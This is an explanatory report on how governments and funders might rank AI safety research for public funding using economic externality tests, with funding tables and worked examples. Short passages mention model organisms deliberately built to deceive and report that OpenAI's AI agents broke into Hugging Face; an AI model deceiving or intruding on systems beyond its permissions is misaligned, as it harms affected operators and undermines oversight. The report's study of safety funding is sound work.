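# Using externality criteria to decide which AI safety research deserves public funding

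## AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. The companies that build the most powerful systems do much of this work. Universities, non-profit laboratories and government institutes do the rest, mostly with money from charities and taxpayers.

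A government that wants to fund more AI safety research has a fixed budget and must choose among a dozen or more lines of work, several of which companies already pursue. When the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical safety research, its guide for applicants covered 21 directions and about a hundred example projects. One way to choose is to rank topics by the size of the problem and the chance that research will help. Another is to look for work that is worth more to society than it costs but worth too little to any private funder to justify the expense. This report calls that rule the externality test.

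### Seven lines of research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted the field into eleven approaches. They defined it fairly narrowly, as research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. This excludes, for instance, using AI to strengthen a power grid's cyberdefences. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and seven of the eleven approaches account for nine in ten of them.

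Learning from human feedback means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Learning from feedback is harder when answers are too difficult for a person to judge. One proposal for such cases is to have two AI systems argue in front of a human referee.

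Robustness is about how a model behaves in the worst cases. A self-driving car that has learned to stop at red octagons may run an unfamiliar stop sign, and a chatbot that refuses a plain request for weapons advice may answer a cleverly worded one. Researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on those failures.

Interpretability is the attempt to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts a person can understand. In one experiment that Delaney and colleagues describe, researchers located a model's internal patterns for ideas such as deception and unsafe code, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening some of them.

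Safety evaluations test AI models for dangerous properties. Some measure ability, such as whether a model can help design a biological weapon. Others measure whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm.

Model organisms of misalignment are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show deception or some other worrying behaviour. Researchers then check whether safety techniques work on them. "Misalignment" means a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study disease in mice and fruit flies.

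Multi-agent safety covers what happens when AI systems interact. For example, two pricing agents from different firms might each behave well alone but settle into keeping prices high together.

Safety by design is the attempt to build systems that are safe from the start, instead of testing and patching them afterwards. The most ambitious versions aim for a mathematical proof that a system will behave in certain ways.

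### Five terms from economics

Whether a company will pay for any of this depends partly on who gets the benefit.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the decision that causes it. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, and the orchard's owner pays nothing. With AI, the easiest examples are costs. If a company releases a model with weak safeguards and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer although they neither built nor bought the model. Research that strengthens the safeguards benefits those same patients, who had no say in the research either.

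A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Street lighting is the usual example. A published method for detecting deception in a model also qualifies, since a hundred laboratories can use it at once and its inventor cannot easily charge them. Research can be a public good regardless of who funds it, so a company can produce one, while government-funded research that is kept secret does not qualify.

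A knowledge spillover is a benefit that others, including rivals, get from research they did not pay for. For example, researchers published RLHF in 2017, and companies that had paid for none of that work later used it to train chatbots. Spillovers are only one kind of externality, since the hospital patients benefit from a safer model without learning anything from the research.

Appropriability is the share of a result's value that the organisation that produced it can collect. The owner of a drug patent collects a lot while the patent lasts, whereas a doctor who shows that hand-washing prevents infection collects almost nothing. RLHF benefited its developers more than the spillovers suggest, because a technique that began as safety research also made chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. By contrast, if a company discovers that its agents and a competitor's become dangerous when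 they interact, the finding is worth knowing, but it is not obvious what the company could sell.

Additionality is the extent to which public money causes research that would otherwise have happened later, less openly or not at all. If a city gives £500 to everyone who buys an electric bicycle, and 80 of the first 100 buyers would have bought one anyway, the city has subsidised 100 purchases but caused only 20. A grant for robustness research has the same problem if an AI company was about to do that work anyway. The grant may still add something if the company would have kept the results to itself.

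### What companies spend

Company spending is the least documented source of funding for AI safety research, and the available evidence is about staff numbers rather than money. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

By a very crude calculation, a planeload of 300 people would cost about $105 million a year. This uses an estimate from IFP, an American think tank, that a technical specialist costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The real figure is probably several times higher, because AI companies pay far more than governments do and the calculation leaves out computing.

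A deeper problem with counting safety staff is that much of their work serves two purposes. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes AI more capable. An engineer who improves RLHF, for example, is arguably doing both. Counting everyone who does such work makes companies' safety spending look generous, while counting only people in safety-oriented roles makes it look so small that Olson compares it to a rounding error.

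Investors have also put about $268 million of venture capital into safety startups, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data-based history of the field. Unlike grantmakers, these investors need a return on their money.

### What philanthropy spends

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest charitable funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The best recent overview is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose author describes many of the numbers as best guesses. These are its six largest funders by expected giving in 2026:

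| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1bn | For 2025, public grants from two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Mostly other donors' money that Longview directs; for 2026, a half-year figure doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate, based on $130M granted so far and a plan to give $1bn to all causes |
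| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | For 2026, a plan mentioned in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | For 2026, the middle of a planned range of $20M to $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | For 2025, one programme of academic research; for 2026, an estimate |

With the smaller funders added, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals include a little double counting because some funders give through others. More importantly, the 2026 total relies heavily on plans and extrapolation.

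"Safety" also covers much more here than it did for Delaney and colleagues. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people in the same programme as model safety. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, wants to support liability laws and speed limits on AI development, among other things. So only part of the $1.8 billion, possibly a modest part, will go to technical research.

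Few people decide where AI safety funding goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at perhaps 30 to 60 in March. If the forecast for 2026 is right, they each allocate an average of at least $30 million a year.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projected in September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The projection covers gifts to all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned share listings. If one dollar in twenty went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expect to give in 2026.

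Stan points to a problem with how this research is funded. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI called in two groups, one of which was Redwood Research. Redwood is a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant and has Coefficient Giving as a funder. If the next round of such grants comes from shares in AI companies, the budget for checking on those companies will rise and fall with their value.

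### What governments spend

The main American body sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

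CAISI, the AI center at NIST, has a small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The center spends the money on testing models, writing standards and tracking foreign AI, so of the seven lines of research, it mainly supports evaluations. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress give a broader figure of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, including the center's $10 million.

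The center has also stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. Evaluations that stay inside the government may still be useful to it, but they are not a public good in the economist's sense, and outside researchers cannot build on them.

The budget for fiscal 2027 is still undecided. The administration asked for $27 million. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, admitting that nobody yet knew the right number. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations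 Bills* explains that a stopgap law, which expires on 11 December 2026, is in effect instead of a full budget.

The AI safety spending of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's university research, is harder to determine. The Senate's bill for 2027 would give the foundation $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That sum covers the whole foundation, so it doesn't show how much would go to AI safety.

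Britain spends more on its equivalent institute and plans its funding further ahead. DSIT, the science and technology department, gave the UK AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and provisionally plans to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The institute tests the most powerful models before their release and has recruited over 100 technical staff. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, equal to two years of its planned budget.

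The institute also pays outsiders to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Not all of this money is public. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, credits OpenAI with £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charities among the other backers. The government promised a second round for that summer. The institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

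The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, supports research on safety by design. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in its Safeguarded AI programme, including specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system does what it should. The whole agency received £184 million in 2025/26, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering expects this to reach £400 million by 2029/30. Safeguarded AI is one of several programmes, so these figures are only upper limits on its funding.

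Britain's package of about £600 million, announced in October 2026, uses the widest definition of AI safety research. Its largest part is for biosecurity, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. A better vaccine might well protect people from an attack planned with AI's help, but Delaney and colleagues would not have counted vaccine research because it is research on pathogens.

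These definitions affect whether governments or charities appear to spend more on AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the latest annual figures do not clearly support this. The UK institute and the whole of ARIA together received £250 million (roughly $330 million) in 2025/26, and the American center adds about $15 million. Charities gave about $550 million in 2025. Including spending by Canada, Australia, the European Union and the NSF would narrow the gap and might close it. However, most of ARIA's money probably has little to do with AI safety, and excluding it would widen the gap.

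## Why markets underfund research, and by how much

The standard argument that companies do too little research comes from Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Nelson and Arrow argued that knowledge is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, so whoever produces it collects only part of its value. A profit-seeking company will therefore do less research than would be best for society.

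Economists describe the result as a gap between private and social returns. The private return is the gain to the organisation that pays for the research, and the social return is the gain to everyone, including that organisation.

### From cheap copying to too little research

The argument starts from the idea of a public good, which people can share without using it up and which non-payers can't be kept from using. Paul Samuelson described the first condition in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the second a few years later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, scientific ideas usually meet both conditions unless a patent protects them. For example, the idea of a steam engine is a public good, even though the engine itself is a private one.

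The encyclopedia shows why people fail to pay for such goods with the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead, so the station is worth building. But if Sally pays for it alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the station. Two companies that would both benefit from the same research face the same problem.

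A company could try to sell what it discovers, but Arrow saw two difficulties. Any buyer can copy the information and pass it on. Buyers also can't judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

Patents only partly solve this. Suppose a company discovers, after long tests, that a certain metal resists heat. It might manage to charge everyone who uses the metal because of that property. But the discovery may also prompt someone else to test similar metals, and Arrow thought no workable patent law could let the company charge for that kind of help. *Promoting Research and Development*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that James Watson and Francis Crick received a tiny fraction of the economic benefits of discovering DNA's structure.

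Charging for knowledge also does some harm. If an idea costs nothing to pass on, everyone who could benefit from it should have it, but any price will put some of them off. So a patent encourages research only by restricting the use of the results.

Arrow added risk as a third reason for underinvestment. A company can't insure against a failed research project, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large company can run many small projects and let the successes pay for the failures, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

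A company that collected a quarter of the value of everything it discovered would fund only projects worth at least £4 to society for every £1 they cost. Projects worth £2 or £3 for every £1 would also make society richer, but the company would lose money on them, so they would go undone.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, because its results are useful mainly for doing more research. Nelson gave a similar reason in the abstract of a later essay about the 1959 paper: basic research helps with a wide range of inventions, and nobody can predict which ones. A company that makes a few products can use only a few of those inventions itself.

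### Where the argument is weaker

Copying is often harder than this account suggests. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued around 1990 that a company needs research experience of its own to use other people's discoveries, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, likewise observed that companies often need to know the underlying science to compete in improving a technology. This gives companies a selfish reason to do some research even if they publish all of it. But a company only needs enough scientists to keep up with a field, which may be fewer than the field needs.

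Nelson also admitted that the 1959 paper was wrong to assume that nobody could patent the results of basic research. American courts had long taken a generous view of what counts as an invention. Nearly a century before the 2006 essay, a court allowed a patent on purified adrenaline because adrenaline is never pure in nature. Later patents covered isolated genes and proteins. These patents let companies collect more of the value of basic research, but Nelson thought they did more harm than good because some owners used them to keep competing researchers out.

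Companies also do more basic research than a simple version of the theory predicts. At Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley studied the physics to find out why, and the resulting theory led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson concluded from the history of the transistor that much basic research starts from practical problems, and listed computer science among the fields where this is common. So we can't conclude that companies will neglect a piece of AI research just because it is fundamental.

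The most serious objection is that competition can cause too much research. Suppose a new drug will earn £100 million for whichever company patents it first, and one company is already certain to develop it. A second company can join the race for £30 million and have an even chance of winning. It expects to earn £50 million, so it joins. But patients would have got the drug anyway, perhaps slightly later, so society gets little for the extra £30 million. Most of what the second company expects to earn would otherwise have gone to the first.

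Economists call this business stealing. If it is common enough, the private return to research could be higher than the social return, in which case governments should discourage research instead of subsidising it. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, mention another possible cause of overinvestment: finding ideas now can make later ideas more expensive to find.

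Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, acknowledged serious theoretical objections to subsidising research. It still concluded from the evidence that too little money would go into expanding scientific and technological knowledge without government support.

### How large the gap is

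The best-known attempt to measure both effects is *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013). They reasoned that a company benefits from research by others that use similar technology, because it can learn from them, but suffers from research by those that sell similar products, because it may lose customers. These are often different companies. Their 2010 draft gives the example of IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola, which all used similar technology, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed in semiconductors. A discovery at Intel could therefore help Apple without taking any of its sales.

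The study measured how close two companies were in technology by comparing how their patents were spread across fields, and how close they were in the market by comparing how their sales were spread across industries. Each measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an identical mix. For each company, the study then added up the research of all the others, weighted by closeness. For example, if a company had accumulated $100 million of research and its technological closeness to another company was 0.5, it would add $50 million to the pool of research that the other company could learn from.

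If a field suddenly becomes promising, every company in it may do more research and become more productive, even if none learns from the others. Bloom and colleagues addressed this problem by using changes in federal and state tax breaks. These changes make research cheaper for some companies than for others, for reasons that have little to do with how promising a field is.

The 2010 draft, which used data on American companies from 1981 to 2001, estimated a social return of 38% and a private return of 20%. Those figures imply that the best level of research spending would be two to three times the actual level. In the published version, the social return was at least twice the private return.

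Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. They estimated a social return of 58% and a private return of 14%. Taken literally, an extra $100 of research brings the company that pays for it about $14 a year and the whole economy about $58. They also found that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, after a temporary rise during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004.

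The gap between the two returns was 18 percentage points in the 2010 draft and 44 points in the 2019 paper, although both used much the same method. So the evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence about its size.

Both studies also leave a lot out. Jones and Summers point out that this kind of analysis largely misses spillovers that take decades to appear or that reach distant fields, which are typical of basic research. It also measures only effects on other companies, so the data would not include hospital patients who benefit from a safer AI model.

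Jones and Summers avoided tracing individual spillovers by looking at the economy as a whole. They asked what would happen if a country stopped all innovation for one year and then carried on as before. It would save a year's research spending, but it would reach every later level of income a year late. The ratio of benefits to costs is then:

(*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*)

Here *g* is the growth in income per person that a year of innovation causes, *r* is the discount rate (the rate at which future benefits lose value), and *x* / *y* is the share of national income spent on innovation. In the United States, income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, and research and development takes about 2.7% of national income. With a discount rate of 5%, being 1.8% richer forever is worth 36% of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of about $13 for every $1 spent. Jones and Summers put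 the benefit at over $10 at standard discount rates and calculate an equivalent annual return of 67%.

This calculation assumes that formal research causes all growth in income per person. If it caused only half, the benefit would fall to less than $7. Jones and Summers discuss several reasons their starting figure may be too high, including slow adoption of new ideas and improvements that workers discover on the job. The figure may instead be too low, because it misses most health benefits and all benefits to other countries. They argue that the return is very high under any plausible assumptions.

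But a high social return does not by itself show that companies underfund research. The $13 figure includes what companies earn from their own discoveries, and the spending includes research governments already fund. The $13 figure is also an average over all research, and the next dollar may do less good, for example if researchers have already taken the best opportunities.

Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, found little consensus among economists on how large the benefits of research are or how to measure spillovers.

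None of these headline figures separates basic research from applied research. If Arrow was right that the gap is wider for basic research, a tax credit that covers the same share of all research spending will be too small for basic research, too large for applied research, or both.

### Why companies may choose the wrong topics

A country could spend the right total on research and still fund the wrong topics. In *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of earlier work, Nelson (1959) stressed that inventors respond strongly to opportunities for profit. But the most profitable topics are not always the ones where more research would do the most good.

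Imagine two companies that can each work on one problem. Solving problem A is worth £100 million, solving problem B is worth £40 million, and whoever solves a problem collects its full value. If both companies work on A, each has an even chance of winning and expects £50 million. That is more than the £40 million from B, so both choose A and nobody solves B. If they had worked on different problems, they would have produced £140 million of value instead of £100 million, for the same amount of research.

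A general research subsidy might attract a third company, which would choose B because a three-way race for A would be worth only £33 million to it. But the first two companies would still duplicate each other's work. It would be cheaper to pay one of them slightly more than £10 million to switch to B.

In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani studied how researchers choose among many problems over time. They found that under competition, too many researchers work on the most valuable problems and solve them too soon, while less valuable problems get too little attention.

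*The Direction of Innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies two distortions. Companies race towards easy projects to finish first, and they avoid projects whose value lies mainly in later inventions by other companies. These distortions are difficult to correct because the right reward for one invention depends on the value of the inventions that companies passed over to pursue it. A government can see what companies discovered, but it knows much less about what they might have discovered instead.

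Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012) is about technologies that are not yet useful. A company that improved electric car batteries while petrol was cheap might have to wait twenty years for customers. By then another company would probably have built on its work and replaced its batteries with better ones. Acemoglu concluded that markets put too much research into technologies that pay off now and too little into alternatives that society will need later.

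Arrow had already tentatively suggested that markets are biased against major inventions. The reasoning applies even if inventors can charge for every use of their inventions. Suppose a product costs £60 to make, competing companies sell it at cost, and the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price in pounds. The table compares an invention that cuts the cost to £50 with one that cuts it to £10.

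| | Cost falls to £50 | Cost falls to £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that an inventor can earn in royalties | £400 | £2,025 |
| Gain to society if everyone could use the invention free | £450 | £3,250 |
| Extra profit if a monopolist makes the invention instead | £225 | £1,625 |

With the smaller invention, the inventor charges a royalty of £10 on each of the 40 units sold and collects 89% of the possible gain to society. With the larger one, the most profitable royalty is £45. The price falls to £55, customers share the benefit, and the inventor collects only 62% of the possible gain. If the larger invention cost £2,500 to develop, it would be worth developing, but no inventor could profit from it.

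The last row shows a further bias. A monopolist already earns £400 from the old method, so it gains only the profit the invention adds beyond that. A company that dominates its market therefore has less reason to invent than an outsider, unless its position lets it keep more of the value of what it discovers.

### What the averages cannot show

Bloom and colleagues found that the gap between private and social returns varied widely between computers, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications, with business stealing in only two of the three. Small companies had lower social returns than large ones because they tended to work in technical niches where few others could use their discoveries. In their draft, Bloom and colleagues therefore questioned giving small companies more generous tax credits, at least as a way to encourage spillovers.

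Individual projects probably vary even more. If ten equally expensive projects have an average gap of 44 percentage points, each could have a gap of 44 points, or nine could have no gap and the tenth a gap of 440. In the first case a government could choose among them at random and do fairly well, but in the second it would usually pick a project that didn't need public funding. The estimates are consistent with both cases, and they don't show whether robustness research has a larger gap than interpretability research.

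Companies know more about their own projects than a government does. The economists Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva note that outsiders find it very difficult to judge the quality of a company's ideas and management. A company that wants a grant also has a reason to say it would not do the work without one.

Arrow thought profit-seeking companies would never do enough research, so governments or other non-profit funders would have to pay for some of it. But he doubted these funders could calculate how much to spend. He thought that, at best, they could estimate the returns on past research and spend more if those were higher than the returns on other investments. That could help a government set its total research budget, but the government would still need another way to choose between projects.

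## How an externality test ranks projects

In *Economic Analysis of Research Spillovers* (1996), the economist Adam Jaffe suggested a way to choose between individual projects. He was advising the Advanced Technology Program (ATP), an American scheme that shared the cost of companies' research. The ATP wanted projects with large public benefits, but companies might do many of those without help because they would also be profitable. Governments that fund AI safety research have the same problem.

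### The spillover gap

Jaffe called the difference between a project's social return and its private return the spillover gap. The table shows three projects with invented numbers. Suppose companies pay for research only if they expect a return of at least 15% a year.

| Project | Social return | Private return | Spillover gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster computer chip | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Test method that a whole industry can use | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
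| Drug that closely resembles an existing one | 30% | 50% | -20 points |

A funder that looks only at social returns will choose the chip, but a chip company would probably pay for that anyway. The test method has a lower social return, but no company will develop it, so a grant would make more difference.

The drug has a negative gap because of business stealing. Jaffe's real example was Zantac, an ulcer drug that had somewhat fewer side effects than the earlier Tagamet and took much of its market. Zantac made a lot of money, but Jaffe thought society's return on developing it might have been negative.

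Jaffe also thought that looking for a gap would protect funders from bad projects. Suppose an applicant says a product will have a huge market, but no company will pay for the research. The market may be smaller than claimed, a company may be willing to pay after all, or something may prevent companies from profiting. Only the last would justify a grant. A large market doesn't help tell these cases apart, because it would raise both private and social returns. Evidence that the applicant couldn't charge most of the people who benefit is more useful.

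To pass the externality test, a project needs both a large gap between its social and private returns and a private return lower than a company requires. A project with a social return of 100% and a private return of 40% has a gap of 60 points, but a company would still do it without public funding.

The private return can also be too low. Jaffe warned that a company with no prospect of making money from a result may leave it in the laboratory, where it does the public little good. For this reason the ATP accepted only proposals led by profit-making firms. AI safety research has a similar problem, even when nobody intends to sell the results. A method for detecting deception in AI models protects people only if developers use it, and they may not use it if it makes their models much slower.

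### A formula for the gain from public funding

A simple formula can take into account how likely a company is to do a project and how much the public would benefit if it did. Rates of return don't measure either of these.

Suppose a project costs *C* and would be worth *V* to society if everyone could use the results. Without public money, a company would do it anyway with probability *p*. The company might keep some of the results secret, in which case society would get only a share *s* of *V*. Raising a pound in tax costs society that pound plus an extra *k*, because taxes discourage some useful work and investment.

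If the government funds the project, society gains the value of the results and loses both the cost of the research and the extra cost of the tax:

*V* - *C* - *kC*

If the government does nothing, there is a probability *p* that a company spends *C* and produces results worth *sV* to society. Otherwise nothing happens. On average, society gets:

*p*(*sV* - *C*)

Subtracting the second expression from the first and rearranging gives the expected gain from public funding:

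(1 - *p*)(*V* - *C*) + *p*(1 - *s*)*V* - *kC*

The first term is the net value of the research multiplied by the chance that it would not have happened otherwise. The second is the benefit of publishing results that a company would have kept partly secret. The third is the extra cost of taxation.

The formula assumes that if public money replaces private money, the company keeps the private money. If a company was about to spend £1 million and the government pays instead, the company is £1 million better off, and the formula counts that as a £1 million gain to society. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK Treasury's guidance on assessing spending proposals, treats grants the same way, as transfers that cost the payer exactly what the recipient gains. The true gain would be larger if the company spent the money on other research with wide benefits, and smaller if it spent the money on something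 harmful.

The formula also assumes that the government publishes everything, and that the research costs the same and works equally well whoever pays for it.

### Two projects compared

Suppose projects A and B each cost £1 million. Project A is worth £10 million to society, but there is a 90% chance that a company would do it anyway. Project B is worth only £4 million, but the chance that a company would do it is 20%. Each pound of tax costs an extra 30p, and companies would publish all their results, so *s* is 1. In millions of pounds, the expected gains are:

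A: 0.1 × 9 - 0.3 = 0.6

B: 0.8 × 3 - 0.3 = 2.1

Public money does more than three times as much good if it goes to B rather than A, although a funder that cared only about the value of the results would choose A.

This ranking depends heavily on the numbers. The table changes some of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Case | Gain from funding A | Gain from funding B |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | £0.6m | £2.1m |
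| The chance that a company would do A is 60% | £3.3m | £2.1m |
| A is worth £100 million | £9.6m | £2.1m |
| If companies did the work, society would get only 40% of the value | £6.0m | £2.6m |
| As in the previous row, but the government is equally secretive | £0 | £0.2m |

A is a better choice than B if the chance that a company would do A is below about 73%. If A were worth £100 million, it would be the better choice whenever that chance was below about 98%.

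So low additionality should lower a project's ranking but not rule it out. A government that refused to fund anything companies would probably do anyway would turn down the £100 million project, even though funding it would bring more than four times the gain from funding B. If some kinds of AI safety research are ten or a hundred times as valuable as others, those differences could easily matter more than differences in how likely companies are to do the research themselves.

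However, small errors in the estimated probability matter a lot when a company is very likely to act, and few funders could reliably tell a 90% chance from a 95% chance. Raising the probability for A from 90% to 95% cuts the gain from £600,000 to £150,000. Raising it for B from 20% to 25% only cuts the gain from £2.1 million to £1.95 million.

Secrecy can reverse the ranking too. If a company serves 40% of the people who use AI, keeps a safety technique to itself, and only its own customers benefit, society gets 40% of the possible value. Funding A then brings a gain of £6 million, of which £5.4 million comes from publishing work that the company would have done in secret. A ranks ahead of B whenever secrecy limits society to less than about 82% of the value.

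A delay has a similar effect. Suppose the results of both projects would be useful for the next ten years, but a company would produce them two years later than a publicly funded team. Society would lose about a fifth of the value by waiting, which is just enough to put A ahead, at £2.4 million against £2.3 million.

None of this helps if the government also keeps the results secret. In the last row of the table, public funding of A achieves nothing on average. The American AI center at NIST, which has stopped publishing its research, may have this problem with any work that companies would also have done.

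### Does the cost of taxation matter?

The 30p in the example is slightly higher than the official American figure. *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in 1992, gives 25 cents per dollar as a reasonable estimate and tells agencies to include an extra calculation that multiplies public spending by 1.25. OMB's 2023 *Circular A-94* kept the figure but made the calculation optional, and cautioned that the assumptions behind it may often be wrong. OMB's director, Russell Vought, brought back the 1992 version in April 2025 with *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

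British officials normally leave this cost out. The Green Book explains that the government usually sets departments' budgets before anyone chooses between projects, so the money will be spent in any case.

The British approach of leaving out the cost of taxation doesn't affect how projects rank. A department with a fixed budget should rank projects by their gain per pound, and the cost of taxation reduces that gain by the same amount for every project. Including it could show that a project isn't worth funding at all, but wouldn't change the order. The cost matters more when a government is deciding how large the whole research budget should be.

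### What would a company have done?

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a company would do the research anyway, partly because applicants have a reason to understate it. In the example, if project A's applicant persuaded the government that this chance was 20% instead of 90%, the apparent gain would rise from £600,000 to £6.9 million.

Asking companies afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In surveys that Jaffe cites, companies said that most ATP projects would have been slower or not happened at all without the programme. That may be true, but any company hoping for more grants had a reason to say so even if it wasn't.

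Jaffe instead looked for features of a project that make a large spillover gap more or less likely. The table lists some of them.

| Signs of a larger gap | Signs of a smaller gap |
|---|---|
| The applicant would sell the result in a very competitive market | The applicant dominates its market |
| The result is a product that would be hard to patent | The applicant could patent the product, or use the result secretly in its own production |
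| The result has many uses, and other companies would develop most of them | The applicant has the expertise to develop most of the later uses itself |
| The applicant lacks the factories, sales staff or reputation needed to profit | The applicant already has them |
| Other researchers would be important customers | |
| The project would teach people something useful even if it failed | |
| | Success would make another company's technology obsolete |

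A funder can check some of these features without relying on the applicant's account of its plans. But no single feature is decisive, and Jaffe meant them only as a way to compare projects that are otherwise similar. A funder might reasonably conclude from them that a company is less likely to pay for one project than another, but would still have to guess whether the chances are 20% and 50% or 60% and 90%.

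Rejected applications provide more direct evidence. Jaffe recommended comparing companies that received grants with those that applied unsuccessfully and those that never applied. For example, if 50 projects narrowly missed a grant and 30 of them went ahead anyway, similar projects have about a 60% chance of going ahead without one. It is important to use narrow misses because other investors will also avoid the worst proposals, so including those would make grants look more necessary than they are.

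This method needs a programme that has run for several years. AI companies' priorities can change much faster than that, so a probability based on old applications may already be out of date.

*Estimating the Benefits of Targeted R&D Subsidies* (Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen, 2013) uses data on individual projects in Finland to model three decisions together: whether a company applies for a subsidy, whether the agency grants it, and how much the company then invests. The expected effects differed greatly between projects, although the subsidies had a social return of 30% to 50% overall.

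That variation is a reason to be careful with averages. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about twenty years of studies and concluded that public support increases what companies spend on research instead of replacing it. This finding supports research subsidies in general, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular company would have done a particular project without a subsidy.

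### When a grant changes the size of a project

In the formula, a company decides only whether to do a project. In practice, companies also decide how much to spend on it. In another analysis of Finnish projects, Takalo and colleagues found that the spending decision was the important one.

Jaffe gives an example of how public money can enlarge a project yet mostly replace private money. A company plans to spend $500,000 a year. The government offers to pay half the cost, and the budget rises to $600,000. The government pays $300,000, but the project grows by only $100,000, or 33 cents for each public dollar. The company could truthfully say that the grant sped up its work, although two-thirds of the grant replaced its own spending.

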